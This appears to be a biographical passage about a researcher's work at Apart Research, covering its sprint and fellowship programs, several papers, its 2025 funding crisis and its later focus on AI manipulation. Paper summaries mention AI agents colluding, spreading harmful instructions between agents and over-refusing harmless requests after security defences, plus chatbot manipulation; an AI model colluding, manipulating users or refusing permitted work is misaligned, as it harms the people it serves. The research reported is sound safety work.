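Hoelscher-Obermaier later helped lead Apart Research, the organization behind the 2022 hackathon. No source gives his starting date. The earliest evidence of his role is a funding appeal to cover the first half of 2024, in which Apart named Esben Kran as director and Hoelscher-Obermaier as co-director.

Job titles at Apart were loose in this period. Kran also used the title "co-director", for work that consisted of research management, consulting on AI safety research, and field-building. Fazl Barez, who had worked on the model editing paper, was a co-director too, and added "head of research" on a personal web page, *Fazl Barez*, from around December 2023. Undated profiles list Hoelscher-Obermaier as "research lead" and as the co-director responsible for Apart Lab, the fellowship. How Barez and Hoelscher-Obermaier divided the research work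 is unclear. Barez also held a research fellowship at the University of Oxford at the time. According to Oxford Martin School's *Dr Fazl Barez*, Barez's role at Apart has since ended, and Barez leads a laboratory at Oxford on technical safety governance.

### From a weekend to a paper

By 2025, a project at Apart could go through four steps:

1. **Sprint.** Anyone could join for a weekend, online or at one of more than 50 sites. Teams worked on a safety question and submitted a short report, with free computing time and feedback from experts.
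2. **Studio.** Over four weeks, the authors of the best reports turned them into research proposals. Apart added this step in late 2024 because taking people straight from a Sprint into the fellowship had been less efficient.
3. **Apart Lab.** For three to six months, fellows carried out the proposed research, remotely and usually part-time. They ran their own projects and became first authors of the resulting papers. Apart provided mentors, project management, deadlines, computing time and internal review.
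4. **Publication.** Teams submitted their papers to conferences and workshops, and Apart helped pay for fellows to travel and present them.

Sources link Hoelscher-Obermaier by name only to the third step. The fellows led their own projects, so running Apart Lab was more about supervising many small teams on different subjects than pursuing a single research agenda. In the 2024 appeal, Apart Research said its mentors discussed each project with the fellows, judged whether it was still worth pursuing, and adjusted deadlines that threatened anyone's health. By 2025 the staff also included a research project manager, Natalia Pérez-Campanero.

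By November 2025, Apart Research had counted more than 5,000 Sprint participants, 485 submitted reports, 105 fellows and 22 peer-reviewed papers, or about one fellow for every 50 participants. Apart was deliberately selective so that it could concentrate its support on the most promising people and projects.

### The case for short Sprints

Hoelscher-Obermaier argued that short Sprints let talented people test whether AI safety research suits them. The most promising participants can then develop and publish their work in the fellowship, which can be "a very significant short-cut". Working remotely keeps the programs open to people around the world.

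Hoelscher-Obermaier entered the field this way himself, going from a weekend project to a published paper with people from Apart. He had a doctorate and years of engineering experience, more than a typical beginner, and Apart wanted such people. In 2025, Apart estimated that 30% to 40% of Sprint participants were mid-career technical professionals, and rejected the idea that it mainly served undergraduates.

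Sami Jawhar joined METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, largely because of a project from an Apart hackathon. Luke Marks, a former Apart fellow who later became a research fellow at Anthropic, estimated that Apart had sped up his career by 1.5 to 2 years. By November 2025, Apart had counted 30 placements at more than 20 organizations. In earlier feedback, 80% of participants had rated a Sprint as worth at least twice as much as what they would otherwise have done with the time.

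All these figures come from Apart's own fundraising, and none includes a comparison group. People who spend a weekend on AI safety research are already interested in it, and some would have entered the field anyway. The success stories show that the route can work, but not how many careers it changed.

In the 2024 appeal, Apart was fairly open about what could go wrong. It said its events might focus on unimportant or even harmful topics, and that it might publish work more useful for building dangerous systems than for making them safe. To address these risks, it pointed to outside advice, peer review and a policy for checking sensitive results before publication. It also worried about discouraging talented people, and planned to collect anonymous feedback on its mentors.

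In its 2025 appeal, Apart Research also wrote that its research might fall behind the field's priorities and that hackathons might produce fewer new ideas over time. It said that it stayed in close contact with leading AI companies and safety organizations, and could move quickly to new or neglected subjects. Close contact helps keep the research relevant, but it could also draw Apart towards subjects that others already cover. Moving to neglected subjects does more for novelty, though Apart Research acknowledged that its preference for them may have reduced the attention it received within AI safety.

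A shortage of new ideas would weaken Hoelscher-Obermaier's argument less than it would weaken Apart's broader claim that Sprints are an efficient way to explore new research directions. A weekend on a familiar question can still show whether someone is good at research and enjoys it.

### Papers from these years

Hoelscher-Obermaier's next AI safety paper after the model editing study came from outside Apart. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen et al., 2023) examined whether language models stick to one answer when a question has several correct ones. Hoelscher-Obermaier was the fourth author and was listed as a PIBBSS fellow.

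The test used ambiguous number sequences. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 4 continues with 8 if each number is double the last, or with 7 if the gaps grow by one each time. A model is inconsistent if it answers 8 to one prompt but gives the growing-gap rule when another prompt asks for an explanation, even though either response would be valid alone. A user who relies on a model's explanations needs them to match its answers.

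Average consistency ranged from 67% to 82%, far above chance, and more capable models were more consistent. Consistency mostly held when the team changed the length of the sequence or the speaker in the prompt. But the models' estimates of their own consistency were inaccurate, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

The team also looked at the probabilities the models assigned to different answers. A model that gives 8 a probability of 0.6 and 7 a probability of 0.3, and always outputs the most likely answer, will output 8 every time. It looks certain, even though 7 has half the probability of 8. Bartsch and colleagues found that even highly consistent models usually put significant weight on inconsistent answers, and took this as evidence that the models compute several possible responses internally. The probabilities are suggestive, but because they are still outputs, confirming the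 idea would require looking inside the models.

Two later papers returned to a subject from the PIBBSS fellowship, the risks of systems in which several AI models interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) is a long report led by Lewis Hammond, research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, with dozens of co-authors including Hoelscher-Obermaier. It sorts failures by what the AI agents want:

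- In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way, as when two self-driving cars keep yielding to each other.
- In conflict, agents with different goals harm each other or the people around them.
- In collusion, agents cooperate when they shouldn't, as when competing sellers' pricing programs keep prices high.

The report then lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely, including unequal information and pressure to compete. It gives researchers an overview of the problem, with examples, but doesn't estimate how likely each failure is.

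This report is more clearly linked to Apart's programs than the other papers discussed here. Apart and the foundation ran a Sprint on failures in multi-agent systems, which drew more than 150 sign-ups and 21 entries. According to Apart Research, the entries led to two workshop papers and two contributions to the report. Hammond said the event ran smoothly despite tight deadlines and drew more people than expected.

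*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025), by Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, measured how making a team of AI agents more secure affects their ability to cooperate. The researchers simulated agents working together on a shared task and tried two kinds of defence against harmful instructions: a general safety instruction, and a false memory of having handled a harmful instruction safely, which the agent could imitate. Both made agents less likely to carry out harmful instructions or pass them on, but also tended to make them cooperate less well. An agent suspicious of unusual messages may also refuse an unusual but harmless request from a teammate.

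Hoelscher-Obermaier was fifth of the seven authors. Two of the others, Kran and research advisor Christian Schroeder de Witt, also had roles at Apart. The paper appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a major AI conference. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety and security of multi-agent systems, cites it. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) adopts "multi-agent security tax" as the general term for this trade-off. It treats coordinating securely without losing efficiency as an open problem, at least when the agents can't simply trust each other.

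*Beyond Monoliths*, a 2025 position paper, argues against relying on ever larger general-purpose models from a few companies. Its lead author was Philip Quirke, a former Apart fellow who had become a research lead at the AI company Martian, and Hoelscher-Obermaier was a co-author. The paper proposes using "judge" models to measure what many different models do well, and a "router" to send each question to the most suitable one. The main safety argument is that users could limit the router to models they approve of. The weakness is that users would then have to trust the judges and the router, since the router would keep using a dangerously flawed model if a judge missed the flaw.

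### The funding crisis of 2025

In spring 2025, Apart announced that its money would run out in June. It had raised about $680,000 in the previous 12 months from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Open Philanthropy. On the crowdfunding site Manifund, it asked for $954,800 for the next 12 months, about 40% more. The team list included Hoelscher-Obermaier as research director.

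Almost three quarters of the budget was pay for the equivalent of eight full-time staff. Apart said that with a smaller sum of $477,400 it could continue until the end of the year, and with $238,700 for three months. With $120,000, it would have to cut staff and all its programs.

Apart Research told donors that $100,000 would pay for four peer-reviewed papers, or $25,000 each. The full budget was meant to produce 10 to 15 papers, or $64,000 to $95,000 each if the whole budget is counted toward papers. That range overstates the cost per paper, because the budget also paid for Sprints and training. But the $25,000 figure is best read as the cost of an extra paper once the organization exists.

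A past donor asked in *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* whether major funders had pulled out, why there was no cash reserve, and whether Apart had hired too quickly. With about three weeks to go, the Manifund page had raised $346.

Apart Research replied at length. It said the Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported it before, had turned down an application that Apart had been confident about. Apart hadn't realized that the fund was itself short of money. Open Philanthropy had also given less than Apart had hoped. Apart admitted that it had planned its growth assuming funding would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024, and that it might have been better to stay at its mid-2024 size for longer. It also thought it should have met funders in San Francisco and London more often and explained its results better. Even so, it concluded that it had acted as well as it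 could.

According to the same reply, money for specific research projects was fairly easy to find, but Apart was short of general funds for bringing new people into the field, which only a few funders paid for. This put the Sprints and the fellowship at risk. Hoelscher-Obermaier was among those who decided to make the appeal public, according to the reply.

The leadership changed during the campaign. The appeal listed Kran as co-founder and advisor, and he was building Seldon, a for-profit company for AI security technology. Apart Research said in a comment to a supporter that Kran had become chairman of the board and interim chief executive, and that his main task was to find a successor. The rest of the leadership team was "Jason and Jaime", meaning Hoelscher-Obermaier and Jaime Raldúa Veuthey, then a research engineer.

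Apart survived, but with a smaller team than it had budgeted for. By November 2025 it had about four full-time staff and was asking for donations again. It had still run five hackathons since June, the largest with more than 1,000 participants.

### A new focus and an advisory role

By October 2026, Raldúa Veuthey was chief executive and Kran was a board member. Apart Research's *About* page listed Hoelscher-Obermaier as a research advisor, without a date or reason for the change. Of the six team members in the 2025 appeal, only Raldúa Veuthey was still on the staff list.

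Apart's own counts grew quickly over these years:

| | Appeal for early 2024 | Spring 2025 | November 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprints | 19 | 42 | 45 | 50+ |
| Participants | 1,248 | 3,500+ | 5,000+ | 8,700+ |
| Projects submitted | 209 | – | 485 | 1,700+ |
| Fellows | 24 | 105 | 105 | 100+ |
| Publications | 6 | 22 peer-reviewed | 22 peer-reviewed | 60+ |

Some of these numbers are hard to compare. There was about one project for every ten participants up to November 2025 and about one for every three new participants since then, so either far more teams now finish their projects or Apart counts them differently. The 60 publications probably include work that wasn't peer-reviewed, since Apart Research's undated job advert *Technical Project Manager* gives a figure of more than 30 peer-reviewed papers.

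Under Hoelscher-Obermaier, fellows worked on many safety questions. Apart's research division has also since narrowed its focus to harmful manipulation by advanced AI, while the Sprints and fellowships continue. This focus came partly from DarkBench, a 2025 benchmark for manipulative design in chatbots, which led the EU AI Office to invite Kran to advise it on testing for manipulation. Hoelscher-Obermaier did not co-author DarkBench.

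The EU AI Office enforces the European Union's rules for the most capable AI models. Since August 2026 it has been able to hold their developers accountable for manipulative AI, but it needs evidence and has few staff to produce it. Apart wants to supply that evidence, which is difficult partly because nobody has settled what counts as harmful manipulation. Apart Research's *Research Scientist Manipulation Evals*, another job advert, leaves part of the definition to the new hire and warns that weak evidence would invite a backlash. Both adverts say new staff will report to a director of research, but the October 2026 staff list names nobody in that post.
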